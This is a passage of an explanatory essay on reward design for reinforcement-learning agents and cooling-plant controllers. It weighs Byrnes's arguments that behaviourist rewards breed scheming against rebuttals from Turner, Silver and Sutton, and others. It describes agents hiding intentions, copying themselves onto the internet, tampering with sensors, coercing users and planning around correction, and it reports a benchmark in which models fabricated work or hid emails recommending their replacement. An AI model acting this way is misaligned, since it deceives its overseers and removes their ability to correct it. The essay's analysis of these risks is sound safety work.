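He accepts that an agent's desires may not match the code exactly, because goals can misgeneralise, but he generally expects this to make matters worse. His agents would keep learning while they work, so if the value function misjudges a plan, the reward corrects it once the agent has carried the plan out. That correction comes too late for irreversible actions, such as an agent permanently editing its own reward function. It also never happens for experiences the agent deliberately avoids, as when people refuse an addictive drug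 because they don't want to become addicted. Outside those two situations, he thinks researchers overstate the problem of goal misgeneralisation. But a controller that stops learning before engineers install it never gets the correction, and the maze results from Langosco and colleagues apply to it directly.

### A trained judge as the reward

Byrnes presents an obvious reply to premise 4 as a conversation with an imagined researcher who works on language models. The researcher points out that RLHF also has a reward function, which is "written in Python" only in a trivial sense because it is a neural network classifier trained on labelled examples of good and bad answers. The researcher then asks why we couldn't train a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and use it as the reward function for a brain-like agent.

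Byrnes answers that RLHF needs only mild optimization against its classifier, because pretraining has already produced a competent model. The classifier just has to favour the model's more helpful habits, "a gentle thumb on the scale". When engineers optimize harder, the language model finds strange answers that score highly because the classifier's training data contained nothing like them. But a brain-like agent needs strong optimization, because it starts with no useful behaviour and would otherwise never do much more than move about at random.

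The researcher can reasonably reply that a language model that over-optimizes against its classifier becomes less capable and starts printing "bean bean bean", which hurts nobody. The KL penalty that prevents this makes the model both safer and more useful, so every developer will want it. The researcher can then ask why an agent that exploits errors in its classifier should become dangerous, when a language model that does so only produces nonsense.

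Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning has opposite roles in language models and brain-like agents. A language model gets its skill from pretraining, and RLHF makes it more cooperative but, on the whole, somewhat less capable. The KL penalty limits that loss. A brain-like agent would get its skill from reinforcement learning, so a similar penalty would limit how much skill it gains. He assumes a much stronger learning algorithm than any that exists, one that can carry out a long plan correctly on the first attempt in a new situation, as people do when they land on the moon or stage a palace coup. With a poorly chosen reward, such an algorithm would produce a capable agent that pursues an odd goal.

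RLHF penalizes a model for moving away from an earlier model, and β sets the strength of that penalty. In a language model, the earlier model writes fluent and mostly sensible text, so there is good reason to stay near it. In an agent that learns from scratch, the earlier model is a random network. A high β therefore keeps the agent's behavior close to random, while a low β lets it learn but also lets it move toward behavior that the classifier scores too highly.

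This dilemma is as severe as Byrnes suggests only if the agent has no sensible behavior to stay close to. A cooling plant usually has a controller already, so engineers could penalize a new agent for departing from that controller's settings. They would lose some of the benefit, since BCOOLER could save energy only by departing from the hand-written rules, but the agent wouldn't act aimlessly.

A reader of Byrnes's essay defended the imagined researcher's position, arguing that checking work is often easier than producing it, which gives the classifier an advantage over the agent. The reader added that developers can make the classifier as capable as the agent, as they already do in RLHF, where both are language models. The reader also argued that learned judges have a decent record, since it's hard to get spam past a filter or a bad paper past the reviewers at a leading machine-learning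 conference (though reviewers are learned judges in a looser sense). But the reader conceded that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, because it found that they may be open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning.

Byrnes replied that none of this addresses the failure he fears most. Nobody can easily check whether an AI would copy itself onto the internet until it has the chance to. He also doesn't think a judge could simply be as clever as an agent that plans and reasons towards a bad end. Such a judge would have to plan and reason towards a good end, so it would itself be the safe AGI that nobody knows how to build. Developers built spam filters and the other examples by watching for failures and fixing them, but that method can't catch an agent that behaves well until it no longer needs to.

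For today's cooling plants, the reader has the stronger argument, because failures like these are easy to see. BCOOLER's facility managers found it much easier to notice faults than to list them in advance, and Ali and colleagues caught the closed-valve loophole in their own formula. A different obstacle is that developers build a chatbot's reward model from a language model, but they would have no comparable starting point for a model that judges valve positions.

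### Rewards that depend on behaviour and rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes makes a broader complaint that covers both trained classifiers and hand-written formulas. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's outwardly visible actions and the state of the world. A game score and BCOOLER's energy reading are both behaviorist in this sense. So is the reward model in RLHF, which receives the text a language model wrote but no information about how the model came to write it.

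Suppose a programmer wants an honest agent and gives it a negative reward for lying. In practice the code will penalize only the lies that somebody detects. An agent that breaks the rules when it can do so unnoticed will sometimes earn reward that an always obedient agent would miss, so training keeps pushing the agent towards avoiding detection. Byrnes doesn't think this motive is too complex for an agent to learn. If MuZero's value function can learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are bad to touch except when they turn blue, a much more capable agent can learn that rules matter except when nobody is looking.

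Byrnes argues that setting traps for an agent and punishing it when it breaks rules would not stop it from wanting to break them. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been punished each time. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is waiting to take everyone to a country that won't send them back, the prisoner will get on it. The punishments taught him which escapes fail, but did not make him want to leave any less. Byrnes still recommends traps, but for checking an agent rather than changing its motives.

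From this he argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a behaviourist reward will scheme, meaning it will pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to do something terrible. His example is an agent in a laboratory that would like to smuggle a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power. Such a copy would help the agent with almost any goal, whether it is rewarded for winning at video games or for writing scientific papers. He says the argument isn't airtight, because reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best possible strategy in a complicated environment. After criticism in the comments, he also played down a passage about a gradual progression from small evasions to outright scheming.

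Osei's cleaning robot, with its dirt under the rug, is a simple example of the flaw. The robot wasn't scheming, since it had no notion of anyone watching. But its reward couldn't reflect hidden dirt, just as a reward can fail to reflect undetected lies, and every reward computed from sensor readings misses something.

A non-behaviourist reward depends at least partly on what goes on inside the agent. Programmers already use one kind, the curiosity reward, which rewards an agent for encountering something new to it. Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an agent harder to align, so he doesn't recommend it. His model is the human brain, where thought alone can produce a reward. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), a collection of ideas to help other researchers get started, he describes someone who realises that a confusing remark made an hour ago was a compliment. The person feels pleased immediately,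 though nothing outside their head has changed.

In Byrnes's more elaborate example, Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button. If he presses it, a planet of happy aliens will vanish and his spouse will get a small bubble tea. The aliens are so far away that nobody will ever find out. Byrnes wouldn't press it, because thinking about the aliens' suffering feels bad in itself, as immediately as stubbing a toe. An agent with a behaviourist reward has no such experience. If it repeatedly breaks rules undetected and benefits, training strengthens its tendency to break them.

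Byrnes proposes a mechanism to explain why people don't gradually unlearn compassion for those who aren't there. The brainstem contains crude, inborn detectors for faces, voices and human touch. While these are active, a second detector learns to recognize other signs that a person is present, including patterns in one's own thoughts. It stops learning when the inborn detectors are inactive, but it keeps working. The thought of an absent friend in pain can therefore still trigger it and produce a negative reward, and because learning has paused, the friend's absence doesn't train it to treat the thought as a false alarm. Without such an arrangement, he points out, a person who was afraid of a spider could shut their eyes and feel fine. Byrnes says that this hypothesis about the brain needs experimental data to support it.

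### Why he thinks somebody could write a good one

Byrnes is more hopeful than this might suggest. He estimates that the genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the human reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code, though nobody has identified that code. If he is right, a fairly short reward function that sometimes produces decent people already exists, and it doesn't have to contain an answer to every moral dilemma. He told one reader that much of the complexity of human values comes from what people learn and think during their lives, and that a brain-like agent could in principle do the same learning.

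He also believes that programmers are better placed than evolution was. Evolution could affect human behaviour only indirectly, by shaping inborn drives that then shaped what people came to want, whereas programmers will choose the drives themselves. He thinks much of the danger comes from agents that care only about how things turn out in the end, and he sees no reason why an agent must be like that. In an older sketch that *Reward Function Design* reprints, an agent that wants paperclips scores each plan twice, once for how well it fits the idea that there will eventually be lots of paperclips and once for how well it fits the idea that humans will remain in control. The word "remain" matters because an agent that only wanted humans to end up in control could take over now and hand power back later.

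Byrnes expects a good reward function to look like readable code rather than a trained classifier, but he says nobody yet knows what the code should be. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) considers an easier approach: stop adjusting the agent's desires before they fit a faulty reward too closely. Byrnes thinks this can help with specification gaming, but that stopping all such learning at a set time is too crude and that subtler versions have their own problems.

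His most recent long treatment, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), discusses two rewards that he believes people have. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward does the same for what the friend thinks of you, and he traces pride and the wish to live up to norms to it. Sympathy Reward alone would be a disaster in a powerful agent, which might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward is supposed to restrain that tendency. But people may behave well partly because they could always get caught, and a superintelligent agent could arrange not to be. Byrnes presents this point as a debate between his pessimistic and optimistic sides, and says that he went back and forth on it for a long time. The worry is serious for his programme because his best evidence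 comes from people who grew up among others of roughly equal power.

In the same notes, Byrnes acknowledges that he does not know how to make a brain-like agent ruthlessly pursue a complicated goal described in words. The goals he thinks he could install are simple, concrete, immediately measurable, or connected with people's feelings. By that standard, it would be easy to install a water temperature of 42 °F as a goal, but not a well-run building.

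### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes that a reward function states a goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he notes that textbooks describe agents as trying to maximize reward, a view he held throughout his PhD on reinforcement learning theory. He now regards reward as a signal that adjusts a network, making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" instead, because "reward" sounds like something an agent must want.

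Turner imagines a person training a robot by pressing a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in the right place. Turner sees no particular reason why the robot should seize the button once it is clever enough to understand what the button does. Its training never strengthened any decision about the button, and pressing it over and over would turn the robot into something that no longer cared about rubbish. He makes a similar point about evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who care about other things. He therefore advises researchers to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximize and to think about which habits of thought a given reward will build.

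If he is right, premise 4 needs careful wording, because the agent doesn't follow the reward function as a set of instructions, and a small mistake in the code won't necessarily produce an agent that pursues whatever the mistake rewards.

But specification gaming doesn't depend on agents wanting reward. The CoastRunners boat circled its lagoon because points had strengthened that behaviour, as Turner's account would predict. He has since said that his essay was about agents that seek reward for its own sake, not agents that find unintended ways to do a task. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on agents wanting reward either. In his post on behaviourist rewards, he expects that an agent trained to write scientific papers would come to want a pleased examiner rather than a good paper, but he leaves the question open and argues that the agent would scheme either way.

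The disagreement is about what happens as training goes on. In 2023 Turner added a note saying that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's choices directly and don't have it predict consequences. Byrnes is writing about planning agents, whose value functions keep moving closer to the reward as long as they learn. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he warns that their motives will end up fitting the reward function too well, including its errors. If human feedback is part of the reward, an agent might kidnap people's families to make sure they give good feedback.

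Turner points out that no learning algorithm forces a sensible person to cross the world to try cocaine, however rewarding it would be. Byrnes also uses people who avoid addictive drugs, as his clearest case of a learned value function overriding a reward. Both therefore accept that an agent can protect its existing goals from its own reward function. Turner sees this as a reason not to expect reward-obsessed machines, while Byrnes sees it as one more reason why a programmer can't be sure what an agent will end up wanting.

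*The behavioral selection model* (2025), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, looks for common ground between competing predictions about AI motives. Some people predict that powerful AIs will pursue reward, others that they will have a collection of habits tied to particular contexts, and others that they will have some nearly arbitrary long-term goal. Each of these motives would lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours, so an engineer can't determine from a high training score alone which of them an agent has.

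This uncertainty does not arise for a controller like BCOOLER, because it searches directly for actions with low predicted energy use. The measured quantity, energy use, is itself the optimization target.

### What carries over to existing controllers

Premises 1 and 2 are about language models, but they matter for sensor-trained systems because they describe a source of sensible behaviour that those systems lack.

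Premise 3 fits the valve agent well, since training on a four-part reward produced its behaviour. It fits BCOOLER less well, because hand-written constraints determined much of its behaviour. It doesn't fit a controller trained to copy the recorded actions of human operators, which can learn from people without any text.

Premise 4 already applies to any controller that learns from a written reward, not only to future brain-like AGI. Ali and colleagues capped the valve agent's comfort penalty, but the agent can learn only from the number the formula produces, not from their reason for the cap.

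The catastrophe doesn't carry over. The scheming agent needs a broad understanding of the world and of the people watching it, and a reason to wait. At the valve agent's discount rate, a reward that arrives in a week counts for about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ of an immediate one, so no plan to get a copy of itself onto the internet could be worthwhile. Byrnes restates his warning in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), which is about algorithms that choose actions by reinforcement learning and search. BCOOLER chose its actions that way, but each action consisted of 12 settings in a cooling plant, and it had nothing else to search over.

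The rest of the argument applies only if a forecast about how future AI will be built is correct. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the people Byrnes criticizes in *Foom & Doom 2*, replied that if methods like MuZero's do come back, developers will probably use language models as components of the new agents. He also expects RLHF and techniques for inspecting networks to carry over. Human text would still shape some of such an agent's behaviour, so premise 3 would be false of it.

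## The view that measured signals and user feedback are enough

Like Byrnes, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect the most capable AI systems to learn mainly from reward, but they worry far less about how to give such a system a goal. David Silver was a key contributor to AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Under their proposal, a network would combine some of the cooling plant's existing measurements into a reward, and tenants' complaints would be used to correct the network. The plant's operator would not have to write down everything that "run well" means.

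### Rewards taken from measurements

Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people can make a language model competent but probably can't take it beyond people in fields such as mathematics and science. They also argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data that could improve a strong model. They want agents to learn from the results of their own actions instead. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system.

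A system that checks proofs provides an unusually good reward signal, because it accepts valid proofs and nothing else. Most tasks have no such checker, so developers use human raters, who usually judge advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and think it limits performance, because an agent isn't rewarded for a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

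"Welcome to the Era of Experience" favors grounded rewards, signals that come from the environment after the agent has acted. A health assistant could use resting heart rate, sleep and activity levels. A language tutor could use exam results, and an agent that designs materials could use tensile strength. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting how tired they feel after exercise or whether a cake was tasty. These reports differ from prejudgement because people make them after experiencing the result.

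Silver and Sutton list more than twenty such quantities, including profit, hunger, "likes" and energy consumption, which was BCOOLER's reward. They accept that an agent maximizing any one of them would not be a general-purpose system that users could steer. They also say that reinforcement learning did not move from games to open-ended work years ago, because games are closed problems with exact rewards, whereas reality has "a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards".

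### Two levels of optimization

Their solution is to make the reward adjustable. They present it as a sketch, one approach among several that might work:

1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a reward. For fitness, this might be some function of heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken.
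3. The agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as it can.
4. The user reports how satisfied they are, and further training on these reports adjusts the network.
5. The agent goes on learning, now from the corrected reward.

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization, because one optimization problem sits inside another. In symbols:

lower level: π(w) = the policy with the highest expected return under the reward r(w)

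upper level: choose w to maximize the user's satisfaction with π(w)

Here w stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward network. The lower level uses a lot of data, all from sensors, while the upper level needs only occasional feedback from the user.

To see how the correction works, suppose the network adds up three signals, each multiplied by a weight, and the agent is choosing between two plans. Each signal is a change from the user's current habits, in arbitrary units.

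| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Heart rate | Reward with weights 1, 1, 1 | Reward with weights 1, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs late in the evening | +5 | −2 | +2 | 5 | 3 |
| Short walks before breakfast | +2 | +1 | +1 | 4 | 5 |

With equal weights, the agent recommends the evening runs. After two weeks the user reports being exhausted, and the upper level doubles the weight on sleep. The agent now recommends the walks, and it will give sleep more weight in every later decision. In Silver and Sutton's account, this is how a small amount of human data can support a large amount of autonomous learning.

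In both of their examples (the other is "help me learn Spanish"), the user gives the goal in words. The lower-level agent doesn't need a language interface, but something above it has to connect the word "fitness" with sleep and heartbeats, and Silver and Sutton leave open how the network would learn that connection. In the hotel valve project, Ali and colleagues made this kind of connection themselves by choosing a temperature band to represent the word "comfort", and they revised the formula when they noticed a fault.

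Silver and Sutton consider the adjustable reward a safety benefit. If an agent's task is to make paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it has used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when they find that someone is gaming the system. They say that adjusting the reward, like human goal-setting, doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also acknowledge that agents acting alone over long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that systems that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

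Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on the idea of learning from experience. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* puts the seed round at around a billion dollars, though negotiations were still under way at the time. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of his investors, Huang and Lin, describe the planned system: "No pre-training. No imitation." Such a system would lack the background that language models get from human text. According to Fortune (2026), the company's method is to have a model learn to maximize a reward that its trainer establishes, so the trainers will have to come up with one.

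### Repairing a reward until it works

Engineers have a simpler reason for optimism, which doesn't involve a second network. They train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like its behavior, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), his reply to Silver and Sutton. He thinks it is a great approach for today's agents and will remain one for a while. The designers of the CoastRunners agent, for instance, could have rewarded it for passing waypoints along the course, or removed the targets it was circling to hit.

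The cooling projects relied on the same routine. Ali and colleagues, like BCOOLER's engineers, could get their formulas wrong at first, as long as they recognized the fault and had a controller that would accept the change.

Silver and Sutton list many earlier successes of reinforcement learning, including backgammon, Go, StarCraft II, a racing simulator and data-centre cooling. Most of these provide little evidence about repairing a faulty reward, because in a game like Go, winning was the right reward from the start. A commenter on Byrnes's post made this point about AlphaZero, adding that developers can easily build an environment without loopholes for a board game, but that doing so for programming is much harder.

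Research on how engineers write rewards for less tidy tasks is less encouraging. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox and colleagues reviewed published work on self-driving cars and asked the researchers about the details. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) cites Knox's work for the observation that engineers typically design rewards by trial and error. It also cites an earlier study by Booth and others for the observation that such rewards contain oversights and inaccuracies even when experts in reinforcement learning write them.

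The title of that earlier study names overfitting as one of the causes. An engineer who keeps adjusting a reward until the agent behaves well has tested that reward with only one learning algorithm, and only in the situations that came up. If the engineer later switches to a stronger algorithm but keeps the reward, which seems natural after so much work on it, the earlier tests no longer provide much assurance.

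### Non-experts who write rewards

Rani and colleagues wanted to know whether people without AI training could specify an objective at all. They compared two formats. A goal was a list of facts that should be true when the task ends. A reward was a table of points for taking a certain action while a certain fact is true, for example 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding a suitcase. The reward for an action *a* in a situation *s* was the sum of the entries for all the facts *f* that are true in that situation:

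R(s, a) = Σ R(f, a)

In the main study, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each task, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour in the video, picking on a screen from only six or seven facts and four or five actions. The researchers computed the best behaviour under each reward and checked whether it matched the video.

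Participants got more of the rewards right than the goals, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier. This was mainly because participants kept adding facts to the goal that were true only halfway through the task. They would list "the robot is holding the suitcase", for example, although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. The researchers then ran two smaller variants of the study.

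| Version | Participants | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that also highlight facts becoming false | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with points for facts regardless of action | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |

Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts can specify rewards about as well as goals. Their results support this, although the samples are small. But in the main study people got most specifications of both kinds wrong, in tiny worlds where nothing happened by chance. Writing a reward also took longer, 149 seconds on average against 82 for a goal. On a scale from 0 to 20, participants rated the workload at 12.7 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and 87 percent found goals easier to specify.

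A reward counts as "correct" if the behaviour in the video is among the best possible behaviours under it, even when other behaviours do equally well. A table full of zeros would therefore count, since it rewards every behaviour equally. Rani and colleagues use such a table in a proof that rewards can express more than goals can. The rewards that matter for specification gaming are the four, out of 45 in the main study, that counted as correct but left room for unintended behaviour.

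The expectation that people would leave things out more often than they put too much in also failed. This result may not carry over to BCOOLER's engineers, who, unlike the participants, did not have every relevant fact in front of them. The difference matters because missing conditions in an objective invite trouble, while superfluous ones merely restrict the agent.

A second group of 15 did the reverse, choosing which of three videos a finished goal or reward would produce. They were right 93 percent of the time for goals and 91 percent for rewards. Picking a video is easier than filling in a table, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for writing. Still, BCOOLER's managers also found faults easier to recognize than to list. Silver and Sutton's proposal benefits from this difference, because users only have to react.

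### Readings and the things they measure

Byrnes thinks the proposal would fail anyway. In the fitness example, if "steps taken" means the steps registered on a wearable tracker, a capable agent can take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. If the reward includes sleep, it can drug the user. An agent told to help someone learn Spanish could bribe or threaten whoever administers the exam. Byrnes had earlier published a similar reply to a design for autonomous machine intelligence by Yann LeCun, another critic of language models.

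Suppose the paint shaker is added to the table of fitness plans as a third row, and that it adds 50 to the step count and changes nothing else. Its reward is 50 with either set of weights, while the best honest plan earns 5. If the weights on sleep and heart rate stay at 2 and 1, the shaker still earns more than any honest plan until the weight on steps drops below one sixteenth. With a weight that low, the step count hardly affects the reward, and the agent has more to gain from finding a trick that works on the sleep reading.

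AI safety researchers call this measurement tampering, which means that an agent makes the measurements look good without bringing about the outcome they are supposed to indicate. Osei's cleaning robot did a simple version of this when it covered dirt with a rug. A reward network could be harder to game than a weighted sum, since it might learn that thousands of steps with no rise in heart rate are suspicious. The agent would then have to falsify two readings consistently, which is more difficult, but a capable enough agent would have a reason to try.

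In another of Byrnes's examples, the agent forces the user to exercise endlessly on pain of death. The user really takes the steps, so even a perfect sensor would record them. The reward omits everything else the user cares about, which nobody thought to include because no human trainer would need to be told.

Existing controllers can't physically tamper with a sensor, but they can sometimes change its reading without changing what it is meant to measure. If a thermometer hangs directly below a vent, a controller could learn to cool the thermometer and leave the rest of the room warm. Ordinary repair handles this well, because someone in the room complains and a technician moves the thermometer.

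### What the upper level can correct

User feedback is supposed to catch such tricks. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system whose overall goal is human well-being would detect people's distress as the paperclips piled up and switch to a different combination of signals. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needs an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes pictures the upper level as a small learning system inside the reward function, with two buttons marked "good" and "bad", that sets the weights on perhaps 100 real-world measurements. He says the original description is vague and he may have misread it. But he argues that if every possible combination of those measurements, a range he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", gives a powerful agent a reason to do something terrible, then a clever way of choosing between combinations doesn't help.

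This argument depends on how powerful the agent is. For an agent that can only recommend walks and runs, most settings of the weights are harmless and the upper level has good options. More of these settings become harmful as the agent gains abilities such as seizing trackers and intimidating examiners.

Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one can also treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward and the measured signals as a means to earn it. Byrnes replies that the agent could then score higher by forcing people to give good feedback, or by changing them so that they show more signs of happiness.

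A commenter found these examples unconvincing, arguing that early in training the agent would be too weak to force anyone to do anything, and any clumsy attempt would earn it negative feedback. By the time it was strong enough, it would have learned to dislike such plans. The commenter expected a different failure, in which the agent learns some complicated stand-in for reward that makes it go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero learns early in its chess training that losing its queen is bad, but still later discovers positions in which it should sacrifice the queen. A good learning algorithm keeps exploring, so an early lesson doesn't prevent it from later finding a plan that earns more reward.

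The commenter's alternative example seems more realistic than kidnapping. People may ask an AI to solve a problem that it can't solve. The AI might give them a convincing plan that it doesn't expect to work, because they reward this more than an admission of failure. Silver and Sutton's insistence on judging plans by their consequences would help here, since the plan eventually fails and the user notices. It helps less when the consequences take years or happen where the user can't see them. The user then has to judge the plan in advance, which brings back both the ceiling that Silver and Sutton complain about and the risk of being fooled.

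### A reward button with a long delay

In the comments, Byrnes himself describes an arrangement he thinks would work for some time. A person gives an AI a bank account with $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if the account ever yields a billion dollars. After withdrawing the money, the person spends a year looking for law-breaking or other "funny business" before pressing the button, with sole discretion over what counts. Nobody has to define a good business, and Byrnes points out that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

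A reward button that a person presses after the consequences of the AI's actions is close to Silver and Sutton's scheme with only the upper level. Byrnes thinks it would work well enough to make a lot of money. He compares it to controlling someone by being their only supplier of an addictive drug, and he expects that control to last until the AI is capable enough to take the button and defend it. A company could delay that by keeping the button in a guarded bunker.

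Byrnes was answering a commenter who hoped that reward hacking would hold back dangerous AI. In the commenter's scenario, a company sets a million AI researchers to work on improving AI, and they produce papers that look good but don't hold up. Progress stops until somebody finds a general solution to specification gaming, which can also make the systems safe. Byrnes replied that the company only needs to withhold the reward until it has checked that the results work. The commenter objected that human grading would be slow and expensive and would cancel most of the benefit of automation. Byrnes answered that in his example the AI does all of the work and the person judges only the result.

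He makes an exception for research on AI safety. Experts in that field have disagreed for years about which arguments are sound, so an AI could earn its reward by persuading them of something false. The reward button works well for tasks where ordinary people can eventually tell whether the AI succeeded.

A cooling plant meets that condition, because after a year the operator knows the electricity bill, the repair costs and the number of complaints. But a controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions in a year, and it can't tell from a single button press which of them were good. Byrnes says the method requires an AI that can learn from very rare rewards. The valve agent's discount rate gives almost no weight to a reward a year away. Today's controllers therefore need frequent rewards, which engineers have to base on sensor readings.

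### Whether an agent would bother with the sensor

The paint shaker example assumes that the agent cares about the step count itself. Another commenter asked what an agent would come to want if it were rewarded whenever someone pressed a button. A stupid agent might be satisfied with videos of somebody pressing the button. A cleverer one would want a real press, and an even cleverer one might realize that the button is connected to a wire and target the wire instead. The commenter doubted that anyone could adjust training precisely enough to make the agent want the right thing.

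Byrnes thinks this is less delicate than it sounds. He thinks agents come to want noticeable things that have tended to happen just before a reward. An agent that watches a video of the button gets no reward, so it learns that the video is not the real thing. It might also understand how the wire works and still leave it alone, as many people do with addictive drugs. But if it ever shorted the wire, it would get the reward and want to do it again.

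By the same reasoning, an agent that has always earned its reward through the user's walks might learn the goal of getting the user to walk, and ignore paint shakers. That would be lucky for the user, but an engineer couldn't rely on it. An agent that explores widely is likely to find an easy way to change a reading, and the reward will then reinforce that method. A planner like BCOOLER has no learned preference for what its readings are meant to measure, which might otherwise keep it from using such a method.

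### Agents that expect to be corrected

Byrnes's central objection is that engineers can fix a bad reward only if the agent lets them. He argues that once an agent is good at planning in the real world, it will treat the prospect of someone switching it off or editing its reward like any other obstacle and plan around it, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. An agent that expects a correction might hide its intentions from its programmers while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere.

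Silver and Sutton suggest giving a health assistant a world model that predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep would respond to a recommendation, and also what the user would say next. The agent could use these predictions to avoid complaints by giving better advice, but it could also avoid them by making sure the user never finds out what there is to complain about. Feedback that depends only on what the user notices rewards both equally.

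Byrnes therefore expects companies to produce better and better demonstrations, and to make a lot of money, without anyone making progress on the underlying problem. He then expects a rather sudden change when agents become good enough to plan around their programmers. There might be warnings, such as an agent trying to conceal something and failing. But engineers would treat these like any other fault, adjusting the reward until the behaviour stopped appearing, and they might conclude that they had solved the problem.

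A commenter described how a reader sympathetic to Silver might reply. Silver could agree that his sketch is insufficient and that human motivation is worth studying, but still maintain that researchers will have time to experiment before any AI can do irreparable damage. On this view, getting the reward right is an ordinary engineering problem and a fairly small part of building useful AI. Byrnes declined to argue at length against a position the commenter didn't personally hold, but he said that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution, and that if it has none, the whole line of research leads only to a recipe for disaster.

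Others in the discussion assumed that repair would work for a while and then suddenly fail, and asked when it would fail. One commenter thought an early failure would be useful because it would force companies to invest in safety, and that a very late one would leave time for AI systems to help find a solution. The commenter saw danger in a failure between the two, when AI could already speed up its own development but couldn't yet be trusted with safety research. Another doubted that companies would learn much from early failures, since they keep releasing systems that are predictably unsafe.

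Nobody in this debate has an example of an agent that thwarted attempts to fix its reward in the way Byrnes describes. His argument is about planners that don't exist yet, so how convincing it is depends on how much one trusts reasoning about hypothetical systems.

Byrnes also considers limiting how far ahead the agent looks, such as by asking it to improve the user's fitness over the next hour. Such an agent gains little from disempowering anyone. He objects that this gives up long-term planning, which is much of what Silver and Sutton want from their agents. A plant operator loses less, because most of a valve's effect on a room occurs within the hour. The exception is wear on the machines, which builds up over years. A controller with a short horizon won't account for this wear unless engineers estimate it and add it to the reward by hand, as Ali and colleagues did with a small penalty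 for every valve movement.

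## The view that systems instructed in words have the same problem

One view is that systems instructed in words have the same problem. Developers now train language models partly on rewards written in code, as Ali and colleagues trained their valve agent, and a sentence can leave out as much as a formula. On this view, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini overestimated how much language helps when they expected a language agent to do what a sentence plainly meant, and even Byrnes overestimates it when he accepts that today's language models mostly behave well.

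Byrnes's coding agent could exploit such a reward by replacing its tests. A language model can exploit it without changing the tests, by writing a function that looks up the expected answers in a list. The function fails on any input that isn't in the list, but it gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. The model was trained on a great deal of text about what good code is, but the reward doesn't depend on any of it.

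*CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a mathematical proof. Someone who just needs the proof may be glad if an agent finds an existing one, but an interviewer testing the agent's ability would call that cheating, even though both used the same words, "prove this".

### Eight tasks with a loophole

For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight tasks that a model could score well on by doing something nobody wanted. Three involve coding. In one, the model has to complete several assignments, each described in its own file, but one file is empty. A script checks only that every assignment has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script, then made up a summary of an article it had never received. In the other two, the model has to write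 a program that passes a set of tests, one of which can be passed only with a wrong output.

The remaining five do not involve code. A sales agent that is short of its quota can log a colleague's sale as its own. A customer-service agent can withhold the rating link from angry customers, and an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant. In two multiple-choice tasks, the model is told which wrong or harmful answer will score well.

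The researchers tested leading models of 2025, including Grok 4, Claude Opus 4, o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so the most and the two Claude models the least.

To find out whether reinforcement learning was responsible, the researchers compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by between 32 and 170 percent. The average rise was 301 percent on the coding tasks and 43 percent on the others, which is consistent with the models' heavy training on mathematics and code. Some of the increase came from greater competence, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat. Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high effort than at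 low, but in three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

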